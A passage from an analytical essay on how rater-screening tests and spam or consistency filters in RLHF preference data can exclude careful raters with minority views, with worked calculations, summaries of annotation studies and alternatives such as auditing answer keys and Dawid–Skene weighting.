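2. The key allows only one answer, and it is the one the screeners prefer.
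3. Raters with the other view lose points on these comparisons, however carefully they work.
4. Some of them fall below the cutoff, and the developer excludes them.

The first step is the easiest to dispute, because screeners try to pick comparisons with clear answers. But they often judge clarity by whether they agree with each other, and a panel with similar tastes can all agree on a comparison that other careful people disagree about.

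### A test with five contested comparisons

Suppose 1,000 equally careful people apply to be raters. Like the screeners, 800 prefer detailed answers, while the other 200 prefer short ones. Everyone matches the key on 90% of clear comparisons. On contested ones, those who prefer detailed answers match it 80% of the time, and those who prefer short answers match it 20% of the time. The test has 15 clear comparisons and five contested ones, and the pass mark is 15 out of 20.

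The average score is 17.5 for the majority and 14.5 for the minority. About 97% of the majority and 51% of the minority pass, so the minority's share falls from 20% of applicants to 12% of those who pass. All 121 people who fail are careful, and 97 of them belong to the minority.

The result depends heavily on how many of the 20 comparisons are contested:

| Contested comparisons | Majority who pass | Minority who pass | Minority's share of those who pass |
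|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| 2 | 98% | 93% | 19% |
| 5 | 97% | 51% | 12% |
| 10 | 93% | 1% | 0.4% |

Two contested comparisons do little harm because a rater can afford five errors. With ten, hardly anyone in the minority passes.

The contested comparisons barely help the test catch raters who guess. If the developer drops all five and requires 12 correct answers out of the remaining 15, 94% of both groups pass. Raters who guess at random pass about 2% of the time under either version.

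The exclusions also change what the reward model learns. On a contested comparison in the real work, 68% of labels from the whole applicant pool would favour the majority's choice. Among applicants who pass the test with five contested comparisons, the figure is 73%. The Bradley-Terry model then fits a score difference of 0.99 instead of 0.75, so the learned preference is about a third stronger than it should be.

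These figures are based on the assumption that everyone in a group is alike. In practice, the minority members most likely to pass are those whose tastes are closest to the screeners', so the data would lose more variety than the 12% suggests. However, some apparent dissenters may hold no real view. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that unstable answers are common on the value questions that matter most for alignment. A careful rater who had no opinion on the five contested comparisons and answered them at random would pass 83% of the time, much more often than one with a considered minority view.

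If no gold comparison is contested, taste no longer affects who passes. Groups can still score differently if they read the responses or the instructions differently. Suppose the minority works in a second language and matches the key 80% of the time on a test of 20 clear comparisons. Then 80% of them pass, compared with 99% of the majority, and their share of the rater pool falls to 17%.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found a misreading of this kind in safety labels. Some annotators judged the whole exchange instead of the response, so they marked safe responses as unsafe because the user's message was harmful. Clearer instructions could fix this without asking anyone to change their values.

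### InstructGPT's test and its changing priorities

One of the screening tests for InstructGPT measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which text was sensitive. Ouyang and colleagues counted text as sensitive if it could cause strong negative feelings. Their examples included toxic, sexual and violent text, but also judgemental and political text.

People from different countries would probably agree that a threat is violent, but they are less likely to agree on whether a remark about divorce is judgemental or whether praise for a national hero is political. On items like these, candidates needed to share the researchers' sense of what is sensitive to reach the 75% cutoff. Sensitive content made up about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model, so testing it separately gave it more weight in selection than it had in the ordinary work.

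The researchers also wanted a team that could recognize sensitive speech about many groups, but a candidate who recognized an insult they had missed would lose a point. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes this part of the selection as a minor case of "self-defeat", in which features of a project work against each other.

It is hard to tell how much this mattered, because Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many candidates failed or on which items. The team they chose had some variety. Its members disagreed with each other on about 27% of comparisons, and the 19 who answered a survey included Filipinos, Bangladeshis and Americans.

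The project's instructions show more clearly how a correct answer can depend on the developer's priorities. The researchers told labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what the researchers said they really cared about. They had prioritized helpfulness in training because the alternative required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse.

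Suppose a user asks for cruel jokes about a colleague, and one response supplies them while the other declines. The first is better under the training instructions, and the second is better under the evaluation instructions. If five of 20 gold comparisons pose this kind of choice, consider a rater who has a 90% chance of following the training instructions correctly on each of the 20. With a pass mark of 15, the rater has a 99% chance of passing if the key was written for training. The same rater, answering the same way, has only a 37% chance if the key was written for the final evaluation.

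When a developer changes its priorities, it has to tell the raters and update the key at the same time. Raters who know about the change can adapt to it, but an old key would penalize those who follow the new instructions best.

### Evidence that raters' views affect labels

If the argument is right, raters' views should matter mainly on unclear items. Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) tested something similar with political sentences in *Whose truth is it anyway?* They ran a preregistered experiment in the Netherlands in 2022 and closely replicated it in the United States in 2023, with about 2,000 participants in each country.

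Participants read a sentence about a party and said whether the party supported a policy, opposed it, or took no stance. Some sentences stated the position explicitly, such as one in which Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult. Others left it open, such as one in which they say many immigrants are crossing the border. Half of the design replaced the party's name with "X".

Participants nearly always gave the researchers' answer on the explicit sentences. Their ideological distance from the party made almost no difference across the whole experiment. The effect was sometimes larger on the vague sentences, at about 10 percentage points in the Netherlands and 5 in the United States, but its direction depended on the country and on how the researchers defined a stance.

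This is only weak evidence that ideology affects labels, and the choice of key mattered much more. Under the researchers' strict definition, the correct answer to every vague sentence was "no stance", yet about 85% of participants inferred a stance when they could see the party's name. The team later added a more lenient definition that accepted an inferred position on three of the four vague sentences, so the same answer could be right or wrong depending on the key. Most of the public would have failed a test that used the strict key on vague sentences.

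van der Velden and colleagues warn that a politically skewed team could produce a biased gold standard. They did not compare teams, so this is an inference from individual answers. Their task also asked people what a party meant, and a person's own values may matter more when the question is which response is better.

Studies of offensive language have found larger group differences. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which annotators who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. It also cites a study in which people in eight countries all considered support for mass murder very harmful but differed strongly over sexually explicit language. A gold item about mass murder would be fair to raters in all eight countries, but one about explicit language would favour those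 from the screeners' own country.

### What developers disclose about choosing raters

Outsiders usually cannot check whether a developer's gold set contains contested items. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) for answers to ten questions, including how each developer chose and trained its annotators. Chalkidis found limited information on this question and on how annotators' backgrounds might influence the data.

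OpenAI described in detail how it selected raters for InstructGPT but added nothing about selection in its documents for GPT-4 and later models, up to GPT-5. Anthropic explained how it chose raters in its 2022 paper, but in later documents it mainly says that it works with outside platforms that manage them. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not make clear whether these include preference data.

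Chalkidis also found that developers rarely explain which objective takes priority when two conflict. An outsider would need that information to judge an answer key on requests like the one for cruel jokes. The survey covers only what companies publish, so some may have careful procedures they keep private.

### When agreement with the key is competence

A developer may not want raters to apply their own tastes. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation, which records what annotators believe, from prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply a single belief set out in the guidelines. A social media company that trains a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive annotation. Its raters can apply the policy correctly even if they dislike it, and any who don't apply it are doing the job badly.

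Their experiment suggests people can do this. They divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave personal opinions, one received a short definition of hate speech, and one received detailed guidelines. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two people, correcting for chance.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
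|---|---|---|
| Give a personal opinion | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

With detailed guidelines, 20 people who presumably held varied opinions about hate speech gave nearly the same labels. In the earlier example, the developer could publish a rule that raters should choose the more detailed of two accurate answers. If raters who like short answers learned to apply the rule 90% of the time, the five contested comparisons would become clear ones and both groups would pass at the same rate. People could also read the rule and object to it, which they can't do when the preference exists only in a private answer key.

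*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* adds two arguments for letting the developer set the standard. A company has a legitimate interest in how its product responds to users, especially in style. And if raters apply the company's standard, the company remains clearly responsible for the results.

These are good reasons to test raters against a published standard, but the labels then record how the standard applies, so the developer cannot also present them as evidence of what people prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends choosing the approach by topic. For offensiveness, it would have raters report their community's standards, and for politically controversial questions, it would give a representative group authority over the outcome. It advises against developer-written gold labels in both cases, because disagreement is part of what the developer needs to learn.

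The middle row of the table also shows that annotators with a short definition agreed no more often than those who gave personal opinions, and that the two groups disagreed about much the same posts. If raters know only that responses should be "helpful, truthful, and harmless", testing whether they agree with the key probably still tests their opinions.

### Where a written standard leaves room for judgement

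InstructGPT's labelers had much more guidance than that phrase, including examples and a rule for trade-offs in their final instructions. Harmlessness and truthfulness usually took priority over helpfulness, but labelers were to choose the more helpful response if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. Two people can follow this rule faithfully and still disagree about what counts as "much" or "slightly".

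In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, some annotators marked responses as unsafe when the model changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Others objected when it asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The gold labels counted both kinds of response as safe, but the written policy did not settle either case. The researchers acknowledged that the annotators' view of changing the subject "has merit" and recommended clarifying the policy. In a screening test scored against those labels, these annotators would have lost points on cases the policy left unclear.

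People disagree more about cases near the boundary of a rule, even when they have the rule in front of them. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in 13 language settings, ten people judged whether each item violated a stated rule. They matched the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% of the time on model responses written to fall close to the boundary. A rater with a long-run match rate of 72.6% would pass a test requiring 15 matches out of 20 only about half the time. Some mismatches may be mistakes in the benchmark's labels, which a language model wrote, and others may come from careless annotators.

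Principles can also conflict. If a user feels tired and cannot concentrate, one response may be more accurate about possible illnesses and another more reassuring. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often a list of principles settles such choices. They had GPT-4o decide which of two responses, if either, better followed each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. In two safety datasets, at least two principles favoured opposite responses on 15 to 20% of pairs. On some other pairs, no principle favoured either response.

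The remaining pairs had a consensus, meaning that at least one principle favoured a response and none favoured the other. These pairs are the natural candidates for a gold set under a published standard, yet the human label went against the consensus on 29% of them in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, which is too strong, because the principles came from a different project rather than from either dataset's instructions, and the consensus was GPT-4o's interpretation of them. When the team had models choose the better response overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices differed from the consensus on 9% of the harmlessness pairs and DeepSeek-V3's on 16%, while GPT-4o's own choices differed on less than 1%.

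*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) discusses these results and concludes that the principles people write down can differ considerably from those they enforce. In a rater test, the enforced principles are the ones that earn points under the answer key.

A longer, more detailed standard does not remove the problem. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, and had them judge whether responses complied with it. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and much of their disagreement came from interpreting the same principles differently. The test did not use human raters. Its prompts were also designed to force a choice between two values, so agreement would probably be higher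 on ordinary prompts.

*SpecEval* (2025) had three human raters check 60 responses against individual statements from the Model Spec. Their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was low. But most of the responses complied, and kappa can then be low even when raters rarely disagree, so we can learn little from the result about how clear the statements are.

A rule about which responses are acceptable also cannot rank two acceptable responses. In a random sample of 1,000 prompts from the stress test, responses from all five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec 76% of the time, by majority vote of the judges. In some cases, very different responses to the same prompt all passed. Neither necklace answer breaks a rule against harm or falsehood, so a rater who picks the short one has not misapplied the standard unless it also covers length.

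## Which raters filters remove, and what that does to the data

A filter can remove careful raters whose views are unusual, but few projects keep the data needed to find out how often this happens. A project has to save the rejected raters' labels and judge those raters using evidence other than the filter being tested. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets but could use only two. Many of the others had no record of which raters were spammers, and several teams no longer had the rejected labels.

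### Three filters and two sets of known spammers

One of the two datasets, DICES-350, consists of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 US raters judge the safety of every conversation. They later marked 19 of them (15%) as low quality, for reasons such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

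The other dataset comes from *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023), which surveyed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk about their pay, privacy and working conditions. Huang and colleagues looked for spam by reading the free-text answers. Fleisig and colleagues used 207 respondents' answers to 16 questions on a seven-point scale; 40 of the respondents (19%) counted as spammers. Neither dataset contains preference comparisons, but both contain judgments on which careful people differ.

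The team tested three filters that use only the labels and need no answer key. MACE assumes that every item has one correct answer. A rater gives that answer with probability θ and otherwise spams, choosing according to a personal habit. If ζ_k is the probability that the habit produces answer k, then

P(answer k) = θ + (1 − θ)ζ_k if k is correct, and (1 − θ)ζ_k if it is not

The program isn't given the correct answers or the raters' habits, so it searches for the values that best explain everyone's labels together. Each rater's θ is their score. The model doesn't allow for a careful rater who disagrees with the inferred answer, so it treats every such disagreement as spam.

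CrowdTruth scores a rater by multiplying two measures of agreement, one with other individual raters and one with everyone else's combined answer. Disagreement lowers a rater's score less on an item that divides the whole group, and agreement with a high-scoring rater counts for more. The third filter averages the kappas between a rater and each of the other raters.

For each filter, the team removed the lowest-scoring raters, a few more at a time, and compared the result with removing people at random. They tracked several measures:

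- Spam accuracy is the share of raters whom the filter classifies correctly as spammers or genuine raters.
- Entropy measures the variety of answers to an item. With two possible answers, it is 1 bit for an even split, 0.47 bits for a 90–10 split and 0 if everyone agrees.
- Standard deviation measures the spread of all the labels together.
- Mean absolute error is the average distance, per item, between the mean label after filtering and the mean label of the genuine raters.
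- KL divergence compares the full spread of answers with that of the genuine raters.

### What happened as the filters removed more people

A filter that removes nobody has a spam accuracy of 85% on DICES and 81% on the Mechanical Turk survey, because most participants in both are genuine. Removing a spammer raises accuracy, and removing a genuine participant lowers it by the same amount, so a filter does better than removing nobody only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

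On the Mechanical Turk survey, at least half of the people each filter removed were genuine, no matter how many it removed. MACE and average kappa beat the starting figure on DICES as long as they removed fewer than 10% of the raters, and they did best when they removed 2 to 4%, or three to five people. CrowdTruth quickly fell below the starting figure.

This is a strict standard. Random removal from the survey would exclude about four genuine people for every spammer, so a filter that excludes one genuine person for every spammer still does better than chance. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a spammer does compared with losing a genuine rater.

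The risk of filtering shows more clearly in the average labels. On the Mechanical Turk survey, they stayed close to the genuine raters' average labels until a filter had removed about 5% of people, and then diverged. On DICES, they diverged much sooner with CrowdTruth. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters by these methods. Since 15 to 19% of the people in these datasets were spammers, following that recommendation would leave most of the spammers in the data.

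The filters also usually reduced the variety of answers. All three tended to lower entropy, CrowdTruth most of all. Standard deviation fell under every filter on the Mechanical Turk survey, but on DICES only CrowdTruth consistently lowered it. Less variety does not prove that filtering damaged the data, because removing people who click at random should also make the remaining answers more uniform. The drift away from genuine raters' averages is better evidence of damage. KL divergence was less clear, eventually rising on the survey but fluctuating on DICES.

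### Spammers who always give the same answer

Most of the raters marked as spammers had similar scores to everyone else and varied their answers about as much. The exceptions, mainly in DICES, varied their answers less than genuine raters did. This is partly because one reason Aroyo and colleagues marked raters as spammers was that they gave every conversation the same label.

Fleisig and colleagues also replaced the real spammers with artificial ones. When the artificial spammers answered at random, all three filters detected them well. When they always gave the dataset's most common answer, only MACE detected them, and only on DICES, where it found every one. MACE failed on the Mechanical Turk survey because most questions there had the same most common answer, so a spammer who always gave it matched nearly all of the answers MACE inferred to be correct.

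A simple example shows why filters that reward agreement miss such people. Suppose typical careful raters each call a conversation "safe" with probability 70%, independently of one another:

| Rater | Answers "safe" | Agreement with a typical careful rater |
|---|---|---|
| Reads nothing, always answers "safe" | 100% | 70% |
| Typical careful rater | 70% | 58% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Careful rater with a stricter standard | 30% | 42% |

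A filter based on this agreement rate would remove the strict rater first and the one who reads nothing last.

Kappa should correct for this, but in the experiment it did no better than CrowdTruth on these artificial spammers. This may be because kappa is undefined between any two of them, so the result may depend on how the software scored those pairs.

Fleisig and colleagues did not study gold tests, so their results apply to gold tests only indirectly. They suggest using questions with unambiguous known answers as an extra signal, along with others such as working time. If the correct answer is on each side half the time, a gold test would catch raters who always click the same side, whom agreement filters miss, because they would score only 50%. On contested comparisons, though, a gold test has the same flaw as agreement filters, except that it removes raters who disagree with the screeners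 rather than with the majority.

The spam labels are another weakness, because they come from earlier quality checks that may have marked some honest people as spammers and missed some careless ones. Some of the filters' apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the labels.

### Filtering raters by their consistency

A developer could instead drop raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues examined this in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts, most of them borderline, for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100.

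People in these datasets rarely rated exactly the same thing twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats. They used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, then compared prompts by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. They counted two prompts as near-repeats if the similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM, where some prompts recurred exactly, or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where none did. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the score changes within a person.

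By this rule, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. Both figures include differences that may be reasonable. People in PRISM scored responses, and the responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. The PluriHarms figure covers seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other.

The other three pairs are a fairer test, because the two prompts in each ask for the same thing in different words. On these, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

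To see what filtering would do, the team used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and computed for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected for as many of the rater's scores drawn at random

The ratio is near 0 when a rater scored everything in the theme alike, and near 1 when the scores varied as much as a random selection of that person's ratings. The team split the raters at the median. The more consistent half rated the prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

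According to the paper's abstract, filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

The team also simulated small projects by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, using only the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The paper's headline figure, that filtering flips 18.6% of verdicts, matches the two counts added together (28 of 150). Keeping only the more consistent half flipped about 11%.

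Even the 11% should be compared with the change from keeping a random half of the raters. That would probably flip some verdicts too, since verdicts on borderline prompts flip easily.

### Removing noise or shifting the standard

Ghafouri and colleagues take the gap as evidence that unstable judgments make the data too permissive. The technical wording of the second reactor request may have hidden the danger from the rater who gave it a 0. If such lapses are common, dropping less consistent raters leaves those who apply their standards more reliably, and their stricter verdicts are closer to what careful people think.

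Alternatively, the filter may select people with a stricter standard. PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and severe prompts, so scores within a theme ought to vary. Suppose one rater gives five self-harm prompts 90 each, and another gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 as they become more severe. If the variance of random draws is 900 for both, the first rater has a ratio of 0 and the second 0.89. This filter would drop the second rater, even though that rater distinguishes between the prompts.

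Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Random answers on this scale average 50. If the more consistent raters averaged 70, the others would have to guess on about two thirds of the prompts to average 13 points lower. Most raters had ratios below 1, which suggests that random answering was not that common. Skimming could still lower the ratings if people who skim tend to miss harm, so the data do not rule out the first reading. But they make it likely that the filter changes the standard to some extent.

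A developer could tell the two readings apart by asking both groups to explain their scores and rate the same prompts again later. The less consistent raters hold a more permissive view if they give sound reasons and repeat their lower scores, and they are adding noise if their scores change without a reason.

The team also found that raters' age, education, income, politics, religion, ethnicity and scores on the psychological measures predicted almost none of their inconsistency. In the PluriHarms model, differences between raters made up only about 11% of the variance left after accounting for these traits, while differences between themes made up about half. People who are inconsistent on one topic are often consistent on another, which weakens the case for excluding a person for inconsistency.

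Li and colleagues did find that raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower harm ratings, though traits explained only about 2% of the variation. A developer who used the consistency filter might therefore see little change in the demographic mix and not notice that the remaining raters were stricter.

### Which groups fail attention checks

Survey researchers have studied more directly who fails quality checks, mostly with instructed checks, which do not depend on taste.

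Rettig and Blom (2024), in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, used a panel recruited at random from the German population. In a question about Germany leaving the European Union, they placed an instruction to click on the survey's logo instead of answering. Of 4,026 people, 61% did so. The rate was 79% when the instruction stood alone and 41% when it was inside four paragraphs of text. Comparing the make-up of the sample before and after removing those who failed gives these approximate pass rates:

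| Group | Passed the check |
|---|---|
| Women | 65% |
| Men | 57% |
| Aged 49 to 58 | 64% |
| Under 29 | 54% |
| Highest education level | 66% |
| Lowest education level | 52% |

Longer texts lowered pass rates, but not consistently more for one group than another. Removing everyone who failed changed the sample modestly. For example, the share with the lowest education level fell from 15.5% to 13.2%, and the share of women rose from 48% to 52%. These changes are much smaller than the 46-point gap between majority and minority in the earlier example of a gold test with five contested comparisons.

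Other studies disagree about who fails. Rettig and Blom review research in which men, younger people and less educated people failed more often, along with studies that found no such differences. Most of that research used volunteers or special groups such as students. *Analyze the Attentive and Bypass Bias*, which examines checks that ask about a short practice text, reports that failure is modestly linked to age and race but has no consistent link to political variables. The lack of a consistent political link is reassuring, since political views are closer than age to the values that divide raters on contested comparisons.

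Some differences come from the design of the check. YouGov found that removing a line break improved pass rates among people with small screens. Younger, poorer and less educated people are more likely to answer on a phone, so a poor layout can lower their pass rates even if they pay as much attention as others. In the German panel, however, smartphone users passed more often than people on computers or tablets.

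Speed limits wrongly flag a different group of people. Rettig and Blom also flagged everyone who spent less than 300 milliseconds per word on the page. About a tenth of the sample followed the hidden instruction but were still flagged as too fast. People with the highest education level made up 44% of this group, compared with 33% of the whole sample, probably because they read faster.

People who fail checks tend to give worse answers. Li (2022), working with R. Michael Alvarez, compared survey answers about the 2018 US election with official records and found that, for every type of check, those who failed were less accurate. Dropping them removes inaccurate answers but can bias the sample if attention is related to the behaviour under study. Passing is also weak evidence of honest work. According to Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, most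 bogus respondents pass attention and speed checks.

These survey studies did not use gold comparisons and do not show whether second-language speakers fail more often. Raters must understand two full responses to judge a gold comparison, so language and education could matter more than they do for a one-line instruction.

Developers could compare failure rates across groups of their own raters, but self-reported backgrounds may be wrong. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 52% of workers said questions about age would cause them to answer untruthfully, 42% said so about gender, and 32% about education.

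### From narrower data to narrower models

If the remaining raters have less varied preferences, the trained model may write less varied responses. This can also happen when no raters are excluded, because majority voting discards minority labels and training can exaggerate whatever preference remains.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues study which raters are in the data and how a developer combines their labels. They collected ratings of chatbot responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and used them to train seven language models with DPO. They then used GPT-4o-mini to score the models' outputs.

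Models trained on women's ratings wrote responses that were about 3 percentage points less toxic than those of models trained on men's ratings. Training on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives', or on White participants' rather than Black participants', raised scores for emotional awareness by about 5 points. The choice of raters therefore affects the model, but these effects were small even when all the training data came from one group. A gold test that removes only part of a group would presumably have a smaller effect.

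The way the team combined ratings mattered more:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Their result from training only on unanimous ratings is weak support for this, because people disagreed on about 85% of the responses and only about 260 were left. The averaging result is stronger support, because averaging also leaves one label per response but did almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting may have done worse because about three raters scored each response on a five-point scale, so there was often no majority.

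The experiment measured toxicity and emotional awareness, not variety, and a model can become less toxic while its responses become more alike. It also did not exclude raters for failing a test. Ali and colleagues also cite *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which found that 21 language models varied much less in their preferences than 15,000 people in five countries. That comparison used finished models, so it can't show how much of the narrowing came from screening.

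A calculation can separate the causes in a simple case. Let β be the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If the model was at first equally likely to write either of two responses, ideal training changes the odds between them to

P(A) / P(B) = e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Take the earlier example in which a fifth of the careful applicants prefer short answers to detailed ones. The table shows how often the trained model would give the short answer on a contested prompt:

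| Labels used for training | Labels favouring the detailed answer | Short answers, β = 1 | Short answers, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, every label | 68% | 32% | 2.3% |
| Only those who pass the gold test, every label | 73% | 27% | 0.7% |
| All applicants, majority of three | 76% | 24% | 0.3% |
| Only those who pass, majority of three | 82% | 18% | 0.05% |

With β = 1, the model reproduces the split in the labels, so exclusion and voting cause all of the narrowing, and in this example voting causes slightly more of it. With β = 0.2, training removes nearly all the short answers even if the developer keeps every rater and every label. The gold test cuts the remaining share of short answers by two thirds, but without the test that share would still be only 2.3%. A developer who wanted the model to keep giving both kinds of answer would also have to change how it trains the model.

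## Checking quality without requiring one answer from everyone

Excluding low scorers is simple, but developers can limit the harm from careless labels in other ways. They can restrict the gold test to questions that have a correct answer, give less weight to less reliable raters, ask raters to explain their choices, or keep every label and train on the disagreement. Some of these methods penalize minority views even though they exclude nobody.

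### Auditing the answer key

The smallest change is to keep the gold test but narrow what it covers. In a suitable gold comparison, any careful reader could confirm that one response is worse because it gets a simple fact wrong, ignores an instruction such as "answer in French", or doesn't address the prompt. A pair that differs only in length, tone or format does not qualify. In the earlier example, dropping the contested comparisons let both groups of careful raters pass at the same rate and still kept out nearly all the guessers.

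Screeners can misjudge which comparisons are clear, so other people should answer the candidates before the developer uses them. In *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) suggest that projects without experts treat a pair as gold if more than ten raters have judged it and at least 90% of them agree. This rule excludes most contested pairs but can miss disagreement from a small group. Suppose 95% of raters choose the key's answer 95% of the time, and the other 5% choose it only 20% of the time. Overall agreement is about 91%, so the pair qualifies.

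A stricter rule applies the threshold to each group separately. The developer recruits 20 careful raters from each group whose views might differ, and drops the comparison if more than two of the 20 in any group reject the key's answer. The chance of keeping a comparison then depends on how many careful people in a group agree with the key:

| Share of the group that agrees with the key | Chance that the group's 20 raters keep the item |
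|---|---|
| 95% | 92% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 70% | 4% |

A panel of four people who must be unanimous would keep the item in the last row 24% of the time.

With four groups, the audit also discards about a quarter of the good items, meaning those on which 95% of every group agrees. To get 100 gold comparisons, the developer would need about 137 good candidates and 11,000 judgments. Collecting these is expensive, but the developer can use one audited key to test every rater on the project.

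The developer has to choose the auditors without using the answer key being audited, for example by reading their written reasons or checking their consistency on repeated pairs. It also has to decide which groups to compare. Raters' traits explained very little of the variation in PluriHarms, so an audit by demographic group could miss differences in taste.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend differential item functioning analysis, a technique from educational testing that compares people from different groups who have similar overall scores. If second-language speakers do as well as native speakers overall but much worse on one comparison, that comparison may measure knowledge of an idiom rather than care. The technique works less well when the whole answer key is biased in one direction, because the overall scores then share that bias.

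Even if the answer key is perfectly fair, a rater can pass the test by checking for factual errors and ignored instructions, then guessing whenever both responses are free of them.

### Weighting raters with the Dawid–Skene model

A cutoff at 75% accepts all the labels of a rater who scores 76% and none from a rater who scores 74%. Weighting avoids that jump and needs no answer key. The standard method comes from medicine, where several doctors may record different things about the same patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true condition:

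1. Take the majority's label as a first guess at the correct answer to each item.
2. For each rater, estimate how often they give each label when the correct answer is 1, and how often when it is 2.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each correct answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a worked example of step 3. The correct answer is 1 for 20% of items and 2 for the other 80%. Three raters label one item:

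| Rater | Label given | Chance of giving it if the answer is 1 | Chance of giving it if the answer is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 75% | 40% |
| Second | 1 | 65% | 30% |
| Third | 2 | 10% | 80% |

Multiplying the entries in each column together, and then by how common the answer is, gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for answer 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for answer 2. The probability that the answer is 1 is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, even though two of the three raters chose it. This is partly because answer 2 is more common. In a preference dataset with randomized order, each side would be right half the time and the probability would be 34%, so the third rater would still outweigh the other two.

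A rater whose labels are unrelated to the correct answers has no effect on the result, so the method cancels out guessing without excluding anyone. Passonneau and Carpenter used it to identify the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 crowdsourced labels per sentence. The data cost less than half as much as labels from trained annotators, and the model assigned a high probability to one answer for most sentences, even for words on which the trained annotators had often disagreed. Those high probabilities depend on the assumption that each sentence has one correct answer, which is more plausible for word meanings than for preferences.

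To see what the assumption does to a minority, return to the raters who prefer detailed or short answers. Suppose 40% of comparisons are contested. As before, careful raters match the majority's answer on 90% of clear comparisons, and on contested ones 80% of the time if they like detail and 20% if they like brevity. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes a simpler "one-coin" version of Dawid–Skene, which gives each rater a single accuracy, a. If both answers are equally common, each label then counts with a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)). With enough labels, the model's inferred answers will be the majority's:

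| Rater | Match with the inferred answers | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, prefers detail | 86% | 1.82 |
| Careful half the time, prefers detail | 68% | 0.75 |
| Careful, prefers brevity | 62% | 0.49 |
| Always guesses | 50% | 0 |

A careful rater who likes short answers gets about a quarter of the weight of a careful rater in the majority, and less weight than a majority rater who guesses half the time. MACE is built on similar assumptions and has the same weakness, even when developers use it to weight labels instead of removing people.

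### Weighting raters in the Bradley-Terry model

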